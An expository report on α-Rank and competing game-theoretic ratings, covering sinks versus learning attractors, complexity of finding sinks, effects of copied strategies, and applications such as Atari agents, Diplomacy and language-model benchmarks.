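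The sink contains every profile except (B, B), which no player gains by switching to. At large α, α-Rank assigns probability 0.2 to each of (A, B) and (B, A), 0.1 to each of the other six profiles in the sink, and zero to (B, B).

Now suppose that both populations consist of A except for the same small share x of B. Strategy B earns 2(1 − x) and A earns 1, so under the replicator dynamics B spreads in both populations until x reaches 1/2. At that point (B, B) occurs in a quarter of all games. α-Rank's chain cannot take this route because it changes one population at a time, and once one player has switched to B, the other does better by staying with A.

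Any attractor that contains (A, A) must therefore also contain the half-and-half mixture, which is outside the sink's content. Biggar and Papadimitriou call a profile like (A, A) a *local source*. It belongs to the sink, but every available switch away from it is an improvement in a smaller game that includes profiles outside the sink. They prove that the content of a sink with a local source is never an attractor.

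A local source can also connect two sinks, which disproves the weaker conjecture. The counterexample has three players with three, three and two strategies, or 18 profiles. In the relevant part of the game, each player picks 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if the number of 1s is odd and nothing if it is even. One switch from (0, 0, 0) earns everyone 1, and no single switch between 0 and 1 then improves anyone's payoff. Reaching (1, 1, 1) takes two more switches, the first of which reduces everyone's payoff to 0.

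If all three populations raise their share w of 1s together, however, the advantage of 1 over 0 is

(1 − w)² − 2w(1 − w) + w² = (1 − 2w)²

which is never negative. The share rises to 1/2 and stops, and then an arbitrarily small push sends it on to 1. The other strategies in the game place (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) in different sinks, but any attractor that contains the first profile must contain the second. The game has two sinks and only one attractor.

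This trick doesn't work with two players, because a two-player game with a source and a sink always has a path of arrows from the source to the sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou's two-player counterexample instead passes through several mixtures in turn, and it depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as the directions of the arrows.

These escapes may be rare in practice. In the game with A, B and C, the route to the half-and-half mixture requires both populations to have exactly the same share of B. If one has slightly more, the gap widens. As long as C stays absent, play then ends at (A, B) or (B, A), which are both in the sink.

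Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, found a more serious failure. In their game of three players with two strategies each, play can start arbitrarily close to the sink's content, with every strategy in use, and still drift away. Any counterexample to the stronger conjecture without ties needs at least eight profiles, because a smaller game has at most two players with more than one strategy, and one of them has only two.

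Abbadi and colleagues study a family of learning rules called *follow-the-regularized-leader*, which includes the replicator dynamics. Under these rules, each player tracks the total payoff that every strategy would have earned so far and favours the strategies with the highest totals. They prove that no improving switch leads from a pure profile inside an asymptotically stable set to one outside it. Such a set therefore contains at least one whole sink, even if the sink's content is not stable by itself.

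### Sinks that are too large

A sink can also include strategies that learning would eliminate. Suppose that in Matching Pennies, where the first player tries to match, the second player has a third option of playing tails and paying the first player a small fee. The game is still zero-sum, and the third option is always worse for the second player than playing tails for free.

No sensible player would choose tails with a fee, and under the replicator dynamics it dies out from any starting point at which all strategies are in use. But its profiles belong to the sink, because a mutant only has to beat the strategy it replaces, and tails with a fee beats heads whenever the first player plays heads. At large α, the second player's population spends 3/28 of its time, about 11%, on tails with a fee.

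Biggar and Papadimitriou give a game with the same structure. Its only attractor is the whole strategy space, even though play that starts with all strategies in use converges to a smaller part of it. That smaller part is not an attractor because the definition requires nearby play to converge at a uniform rate, and in this game play does not. They suggest that a weaker definition would predict more.

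### Conditions that restore the match

For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test that uses the sizes of the payoffs. It applies to every 2×2 part of the game in which exactly three of the four profiles belong to the sink. At the profile diagonally opposite the missing one, it adds up what each player would gain by switching to the other strategy in that part, counting losses as negative. If the sum is never positive, the sink's content is an attractor. Zero-sum games always pass. The game with A, B and C fails, because each player gains 1 by leaving (A, A) for B. In other games, the content of a sink that fails the test could still be an attractor.

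With more players, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that a sink consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor of the replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Abbadi and colleagues add a payoff condition that guarantees stability for any number of players and any set of profiles. It is still unknown whether every sink that is not an attractor has a local source, if mixed profiles count as possible local sources.

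### An attractor with no fixed shares

Even if a sink's content is an attractor, α-Rank's scores may not describe how much time learning spends at each profile. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game, the classic example of learning that never settles, shows this. In one version, two players each choose one of three positions on a circle. If they choose the same position, the first player earns 1 and the second 0. If the second player is one step ahead, the second earns 1 and the first 0. Otherwise both lose 1.

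The second player keeps stepping ahead and the first keeps catching up, so play cycles through six profiles. These six form the only sink, and the other three profiles lead into it. *Preference graphs* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that the sink gives a sharper prediction than the only Nash equilibrium, which mixes all the strategies. At large α, α-Rank gives each of the six profiles a score of 1/6.

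Under a continuous version of fictitious play, however, play stays longer at each profile than at the one before. Each switch has to outweigh a longer history of the opponent's choices. If Tₙ is the time spent on the nth visit to a profile, then in this version of the game

Tₙ₊₃ = 2Tₙ₊₂ + Tₙ₊₁ + Tₙ

In the long run, each visit lasts about 2.55 times as long as the previous one, and each lap about 270 times as long. A profile accounts for about 61% of all the time so far when play leaves it, and its share falls to 0.6% just before play returns. The shares swing between these values forever, so no fixed set of scores can match them.

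Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that laps under the replicator dynamics approach the same pattern. To test whether a given cycle is stable, they use a matrix that maps the accumulated payoffs at the start of a lap to those at the end. The cycle is stable only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the growth per lap, exceeds 1 and the matching eigenvector visits the profiles in the right order. The test takes polynomial time for a given cycle, but nobody knows whether a stable cycle can be found in polynomial time.

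### Weighting sinks by where play starts

If there are several sinks, α-Rank divides the score among them by occasionally letting play escape. Hakim and colleagues instead calculate how likely play is to reach each sink first. The evaluator supplies a probability for each starting profile. Players then switch at random to strategies that improve their payoffs, with probabilities proportional to the gains, and play stays in the first sink it enters.

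At a mismatched profile in the Stag Hunt, the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 1. Play therefore goes to (Hare, Hare) with probability 3/4 and to (Stag, Stag) with probability 1/4. If all four profiles are equally likely starting points, the results differ widely from those of α-Rank:

| Method | (Stag, Stag) | (Hare, Hare) |
|---|---|---|
| First sink reached, uniform start | 37.5% | 62.5% |
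| α-Rank, m = 50, α = 0.1 | 0.006% | 99.99% |
| Perturbed infinite-α variant, ε = 0.01 | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The first row depends on the starting distribution. Hunters who start at (Stag, Stag) always stay there, and an evaluator comparing trained agents may have no good reason to prefer one starting distribution to another. α-Rank avoids that choice by describing a run so long that the start no longer matters. For learners that stop long before their first escape from a sink, the starting point predicts where they end up better than α-Rank does.

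Starting-point weights can also be less sensitive to the units of the payoffs. Multiplying the first player's payoffs in Battle of the Sexes by ten shifts almost all of α-Rank's score to (M, M), but play from a uniform start is still equally likely to reach (O, O) or (M, M) first. This is because play from (O, M) now goes to (M, M) with probability 10/11, and play from (M, O) goes to (O, O) with the same probability.

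Ties make the calculation harder because Hakim and colleagues give switches that leave the payoff unchanged a vanishingly small probability. Play can spend a very long time in a group of profiles that it can leave only through a tie. Their algorithm replaces each such group with a single node, weights the node's exits by the long-run share of time play spends at each profile in the group, and repeats this until no such groups remain. It runs in time at most of order E^(4/3) for a graph with E arrows. If play starts from mixed profiles, they estimate the answer by simulating a noisy version of the replicator dynamics.

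### The cost of finding a sink

Standard graph algorithms find the sinks in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, without needing a value of α or a stationary distribution. Hakim and colleagues show that most of the arrows are unnecessary. For each player and each choice by the others, it is enough to sort the player's strategies by payoff and draw arrows only between neighbours in that order. Every improving switch can still be made in one or more steps, so the sinks stay the same. In a two-player game with 1,000 strategies per player and no ties, this reduces the number of arrows from 999 million to about 2 million.

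The running time is then almost linear in the size of the payoff table, but the table still covers k^N profiles. An evaluator could try to avoid filling in the whole table by starting at one profile, simulating only the matches needed to find improving switches, and following those switches at random. This walk always reaches a sink eventually, but it can be exponentially long, and there may be no quick way to tell whether it has reached one.

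Fabrikant and Papadimitriou proved in 2008 that deciding whether a given profile is in a sink can be *PSPACE-hard* when a game has a short description. They proved this for graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours, and for a model of internet routing. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

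Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria*, extended the result to several more classes, including weighted congestion games, in which players of different sizes share resources that slow down as the load increases. Their proof builds a game that simulates a computer. One player's strategy records the machine's internal state, another's records the position of its reading head, and each memory cell has a player whose strategy records its contents. The players run the program step by step through improving switches. The machine either halts or erases its memory and starts again, so the starting profile is in a sink exactly when the machine runs forever.

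They prove the same hardness for anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each option but not on which ones. The symmetry reduction that shrinks α-Rank's chain does not apply to these games in general, because each player can have a different payoff function. Approximate pure Nash equilibria, by contrast, take polynomial time to find in anonymous games.

In a maximum-cut game without ties, the hard part of α-Rank is finding which sink ranks first. Testing whether a profile is in a sink takes only one check per player, because a profile is in a sink exactly when no player gains by switching. In the games that Mirrokni and Skopalik study, even deciding whether a profile is in a sink is hard. They point out that this also rules out a fast method for approximating how often a long random walk visits a given profile, since any such method would have to distinguish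 a frequency of zero from a positive one.

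## How α-Rank compares with other ratings, and where it is used

Any method that uses the full payoff table must handle the same growth in the number of profiles, so only part of the data and computation α-Rank needs is a disadvantage in a comparison. Four other kinds of rating also go beyond Elo, and some need much less data.

Nash averaging, the oldest of these alternatives, was proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues along with their criticism of Elo. It rates a strategy by its average payoff against the most evenly spread Nash equilibrium, and it works only for two-player zero-sum games. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any number of players by using a different kind of equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a version whose ratings don't change when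 copies of a strategy are added. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) instead applies voting methods, treating each task, or each game played, as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents that took part.

### The same game under different ratings

The newer equilibrium methods rely on correlation between players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, illustrate this with two drivers approaching a crossing. If both stop, each earns 4. If only one goes, that driver earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both go, they earn nothing. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin and earns 2.5 on average. A traffic light that randomly picks which driver goes raises the average to 3, and neither driver gains by disobeying it.

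A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over strategy profiles. A mediator draws a profile from it and privately tells each player its part, and no player can do better by ignoring the advice. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. This allows more distributions and makes an equilibrium easier to compute.

At large α, α-Rank gives half its score to each profile in which one driver goes and the other stops, which is exactly the traffic light's distribution. The ratings still differ, because each method reads something else from it:

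| Rating | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| α-Rank: share of time the population spends on the strategy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff rating (2022): average payoff when the player uses it | 5 | 1 |
| Deviation rating (2025): average change from always using it instead of obeying | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A driver who always goes earns 5 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 2.5, which is 0.5 less than the driver would earn by following the light. Always stopping also earns 2.5 on average. Nash averaging does not apply, since the game is not zero-sum. A voting method would rank Go first, because when one driver goes and the other stops, the one who goes earns more.

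### Which costs α-Rank shares with its rivals

The table uses maximal lotteries, the voting method that Lanctot and colleagues favour, to represent voting.

| Method | Data | Size of the problem | Strategies in a cycle | Unique? | Effect of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-Rank | Payoffs at every profile | k^N profiles | Share the score, not always equally | Yes, at finite α | Changes other scores |
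| Nash averaging | Payoffs for every pairing, or every agent on every task | k² pairings; two players only | Tie if the equilibrium uses them | Yes | None |
| Payoff ratings | Payoffs at every profile | k^N profiles | Usually tie | Yes, with the most even equilibrium | Copies tie, but ratings can change |
| Deviation ratings | Payoffs at every profile | k^N profiles, up to Nk linear programs | Usually tie | Yes | None |
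| Maximal lotteries | Which agent finished ahead of which | Square of the number of agents | Share the win | Not always | Copies share the original's probability |

The payoff and deviation ratings search for a distribution over all k^N profiles. Their constraints compare what a player earns at a profile with what it would earn after switching strategies, and α-Rank turns the same payoff differences into fixation probabilities. A game with ten players and four strategies each has 31.5 million such differences. α-Rank's matrix has 32.5 million non-zero entries, one for each difference and one for the chance of staying at each profile.

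Eleven years before the α-Rank paper, its co-author Papadimitriou made much the same point as its critics. In a 2008 article, he and Roughgarden wrote that computing correlated equilibria from a full table is easy "for the wrong reason", namely that the input is already exponentially long.

Computing deviation ratings can still take exponentially many trials if the evaluator has a simulator instead of a payoff table. In a game where all players earn 1 at one hidden profile and 0 everywhere else, deviation ratings are 0 for the strategies in that profile and −1 for all others. Anyone who has the ratings can therefore identify the profile, so computing them takes as many trials in the worst case as finding α-Rank's top profile.

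α-Rank's own difficulties are the choice of α and the long waits between sinks. Deviation ratings avoid both, but they can require one linear program after another, up to the total number of strategies. For ten players with four strategies each, that means as many as 40 programs with about a million unknowns apiece. The payoff ratings have a precision problem of their own. A strategy that is strictly worse than another may get almost no probability, and its rating is an average over just those rare cases. Marris and colleagues suggest accepting a looser approximation to equilibrium, which spreads the probability more widely.

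### Seven-player Diplomacy without a payoff table

Voting methods avoid a payoff table that grows with the number of players because they use only the games that were played. Lanctot and colleagues tested these methods on 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, played by 52,958 people. If each person is treated as a strategy, the full payoff table has about 8 × 10³³ entries (the paper gives 10³²), which is too many for α-Rank or the equilibrium methods.

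Voting methods treat each game as a ballot that ranks its seven players. A table comparing every pair of people would have 2.8 billion entries (not 2.8 million, as printed in the paper), but nearly all would be empty because the games contain only 652,029 head-to-head results.

Lanctot and colleagues ranked the players using 28,049 games and tested how well the ranking predicted the other 3,000, over 50 random splits. Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an agent beats more often than it loses to, did best and clearly outperformed Elo. Borda count, which awards points for each place in a game, did worse than Elo, so the choice of voting rule matters.

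Unlike α-Rank, these rules rank individuals rather than combinations. A Diplomacy player who does well only alongside a certain ally gets a single overall position. To find out which seven agents form a stable combination, an evaluator still needs results for combinations.

### Correlated equilibria from a short description

A game with many players may have a short description, for example if each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. For many such games, an algorithm by Papadimitriou and Roughgarden finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. These include graphical and anonymous games, in which even testing whether a profile belongs to a sink can be PSPACE-hard.

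The direct way to compute a correlated equilibrium is to solve a linear program with one unknown for every profile. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden work on its *dual*, a companion problem with few unknowns but one constraint for every profile. They know the dual has no solution, but search for one anyway with the ellipsoid method, which repeatedly cuts away part of the region where a solution could be. To make each cut, they compute the stationary distribution of a small Markov chain for each player, with one state per strategy. Each cut corresponds to a set of independent mixed strategies, one for each player. When the search fails, a much smaller linear program combines these sets into a correlated equilibrium, and the algorithm never has to list the profiles.

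*Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) showed that the original algorithm can fail to produce an exact equilibrium, although a careful version still gets as close as desired in polynomial time. In *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown later showed how to compute exact equilibria.

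This does not yet give evaluators a rating that is fast to compute, because the algorithm finds some correlated equilibrium and a rating has to use the same one every time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, for example, is NP-hard in most of the classes of games they study. The exceptions are anonymous games and graphical games whose networks are close to trees.

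### Cycles, ties and units

In two-player zero-sum games, Nash averaging gives the same rating to every strategy that the equilibrium uses. The payoff ratings introduced in 2022 extend this to larger games, but outside the zero-sum case the strategies in the equilibrium tend to have equal ratings and are not guaranteed to.

Marris and colleagues illustrated such ties by treating the 20 football clubs of the 2018/19 Premier League as strategies. Liverpool came out ahead against every club except Manchester City. City only drew with Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle, and Chelsea, Crystal Palace and Leicester beat each other in a cycle. The equilibrium put most of its probability on the clubs in this cycle, so mid-table clubs shared the top rating.

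That makes sense if an opponent can choose a club to counter yours, but less sense for predicting a league season, in which every club plays the same opponents. The same objection applies to α-Rank, because a weak agent can score well by beating one strong agent.

In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal wins, α-Rank and the payoff ratings both produce a three-way tie. The strategies tie under α-Rank because they have equal shares of time, and under the payoff ratings because they have equal payoffs. If the players choose according to α-Rank's distribution, the strategies' average payoffs are 0.567, 0.533 and 0.400.

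Lanctot and colleagues compared α-Rank with Nash averaging and voting on eight agents that had played 54 Atari video games. One player chose the agent and the other chose the video game, which makes 432 profiles. Nash averaging put all its weight on four video games and produced a four-way tie for first among the agents. α-Rank gave each video game between 0.5% and 5.7% of the weight and ranked Rainbow, an agent that combines several learning techniques, first. Its ranking differed from those of most voting methods only in third to fifth place.

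α-Rank used more of the games because a task mutant only has to be harder for the current agent than the task it replaces. In a Nash equilibrium, the task player uses only the tasks that are hardest for the whole mixture of agents. Both methods need comparable scores across tasks, so Lanctot and colleagues rescaled each game's scores to lie between 0 and 1. Voting did not require this, because it compares agents only within a game.

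Adding a human and a random player to the data changed three of Nash averaging's four games. The study did not repeat this test for α-Rank.

Deviation ratings can also depend on units. In Battle of the Sexes, they rank the movies (−1) above the opera (−1.5) for the second player. If the first player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, both of the second player's ratings become −1.2. (These figures come from solving the linear programs by hand, not from the paper.) This happens because the method compares losses across players when it picks the strictest equilibrium. Choosing the most even exact equilibrium avoids the problem, because rescaling one player's payoffs does not change which distributions are equilibria.

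### What a copied strategy does to the scores

Suppose an evaluator ranks Rock, Paper and Scissors with single-population α-Rank at large α, and each strategy scores 1/3. The evaluator then adds an exact copy of Rock. The following calculation of the new scores is original to this report.

There are now four strategies, so each possible mutant appears with probability 1/3. Better mutants always take over and worse ones never do, while the flows between the two Rocks cancel because the Rocks have equal scores. Write R for the score of each Rock, P for Paper and S for Scissors:

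- The chain enters Paper from either Rock and leaves it for Scissors, so 2R = P.
- The chain enters Scissors from Paper and can leave it for either Rock, so P = 2S.

The scores must add up to one, which gives **P = 0.4, S = 0.2 and R = 0.2 for each Rock**. Paper now ranks first, although the strategies play as before. Its score rises because the chain can now enter it from two strategies but still leaves it for only one. Scissors' score falls because two strategies can now replace it.

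| Rating after copying Rock | Paper | Scissors | Each Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-Rank, one population | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Elo, relative to Rock | +92 | −92 | 0 |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation rating | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With c copies of Rock in total, Paper scores c/(2c + 1) and Scissors scores 1/(2c + 1). With ten copies, Paper's score rises to 0.48 and Scissors' score falls to 0.05.

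Removing exact duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem. If one Rock beats the other by a tiny margin, their scores become 0.3 and 0.1, but Paper still gets 0.4 and Scissors 0.2. Near-copies are common when researchers rank snapshots from a single training run, as in the AlphaZero test, so how often they save snapshots could affect the ranking.

Marris and colleagues prove that deviation ratings do not change when a strategy is copied, in games with any number of players. A copy adds a constraint identical to an existing one and lets a distribution split probability between the copies. Neither effect changes what players can gain or lose by deviating. The 2022 payoff ratings rate two copies equally, but the most even equilibrium gives the pair more probability than it gave the original, which can shift the other ratings.

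Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should count copies of *tasks*. Balduzzi and colleagues want it to ignore them, so that nobody can bias a benchmark by adding many similar tasks. Lanctot and colleagues want evaluators to be able to give important tasks more weight, which voting allows by counting a task more than once. Their preferred method ignores copies of agents but not copies of tasks.

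### Where researchers use α-Rank

OpenSpiel computes the scores and can also draw the Markov chain for the highest-scoring profiles, as its documentation shows, so users can see which profiles replace which. Lanctot and colleagues used this implementation for their Atari comparison.

*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* is a more recent paper that applies α-Rank to a game in which two agents colour a map together. The map has ten blocks, and neighbouring blocks should have different colours. Each agent has one of 11 styles, such as a preference for warm colours or large blocks, which makes 121 profiles. The researchers simulated 5,000 games for each profile, or 605,000 in all.

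The winning pair combined an agent that prefers warm colours and small blocks with one that prefers cool colours and large blocks. This result is plausible because two such agents rarely want the same block or colour. This profile scored 0.42 at α = 2 and almost 1 at α = 10.

The paper contrasts this winner with the game's Nash equilibria, but the winner is not one of the two equilibria it lists. A profile that receives the whole score at large α is a sink by itself, and therefore a Nash equilibrium. The payoff table and the list of equilibria are thus inconsistent, and at least one of them is wrong.

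Chance may also have affected the ranking. Both agents choose from the same styles, so if the two seats are interchangeable, the winning pair should keep its score when the agents swap styles, but the swapped pair is not among the top six. The paper gives average payoffs of 3.18 for the best style and 3.13 for the worst, so small sampling errors could reverse many arrows in the response graph.

These applications are all small:

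| Application | Players | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSpiel's Kuhn poker example | 3 | 64 |
| Map colouring (2025) | 2 | 121 |
| Atari comparison (2023) | 2 (agent and task) | 432 |

It is unclear whether any evaluation of language models from 2025 or 2026 computes α-Rank. The game-based evaluations by Marris and colleagues and by Google DeepMind and Kaggle use other ratings.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, which has 18 tasks. In their three-player game, two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. Each model player's payoff is its model's score lead over the other on that task, and the task player's payoff is the size of the gap. On data from August 2024, the method ranked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro joint first, because each was strong on different tasks. α-Rank could take the same game as input. With 30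 models, the game would have 16,200 profiles, but the evaluator could calculate all the payoffs from 540 benchmark scores.

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science company Kaggle, has language models play ten games, including chess, poker and a word-association game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the language models with a Bradley–Terry model, which, like Elo, predicts results from a single strength rating per competitor. It gives each game equal total weight so that a quick game with many matches can't dominate the ranking.

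A single strength rating per model cannot represent cycles, but it lets the evaluators estimate matchups from incomplete data. Their scheduler runs fewer matches between two models once confidence about which is stronger exceeds 95%, which cut the number of matches by 61.7%. α-Rank has no such model of strength, so using it would require the missing results or a separate way to estimate them.

Eight of the games have two players, and the other two have teams of two in which both teammates are the same model. With 20 models, each game has only 400 profiles, so the number of players was not the obstacle. If Plomecka and colleagues allowed mixed teams and treated each seat as a separate player, each team game would have 160,000 profiles.
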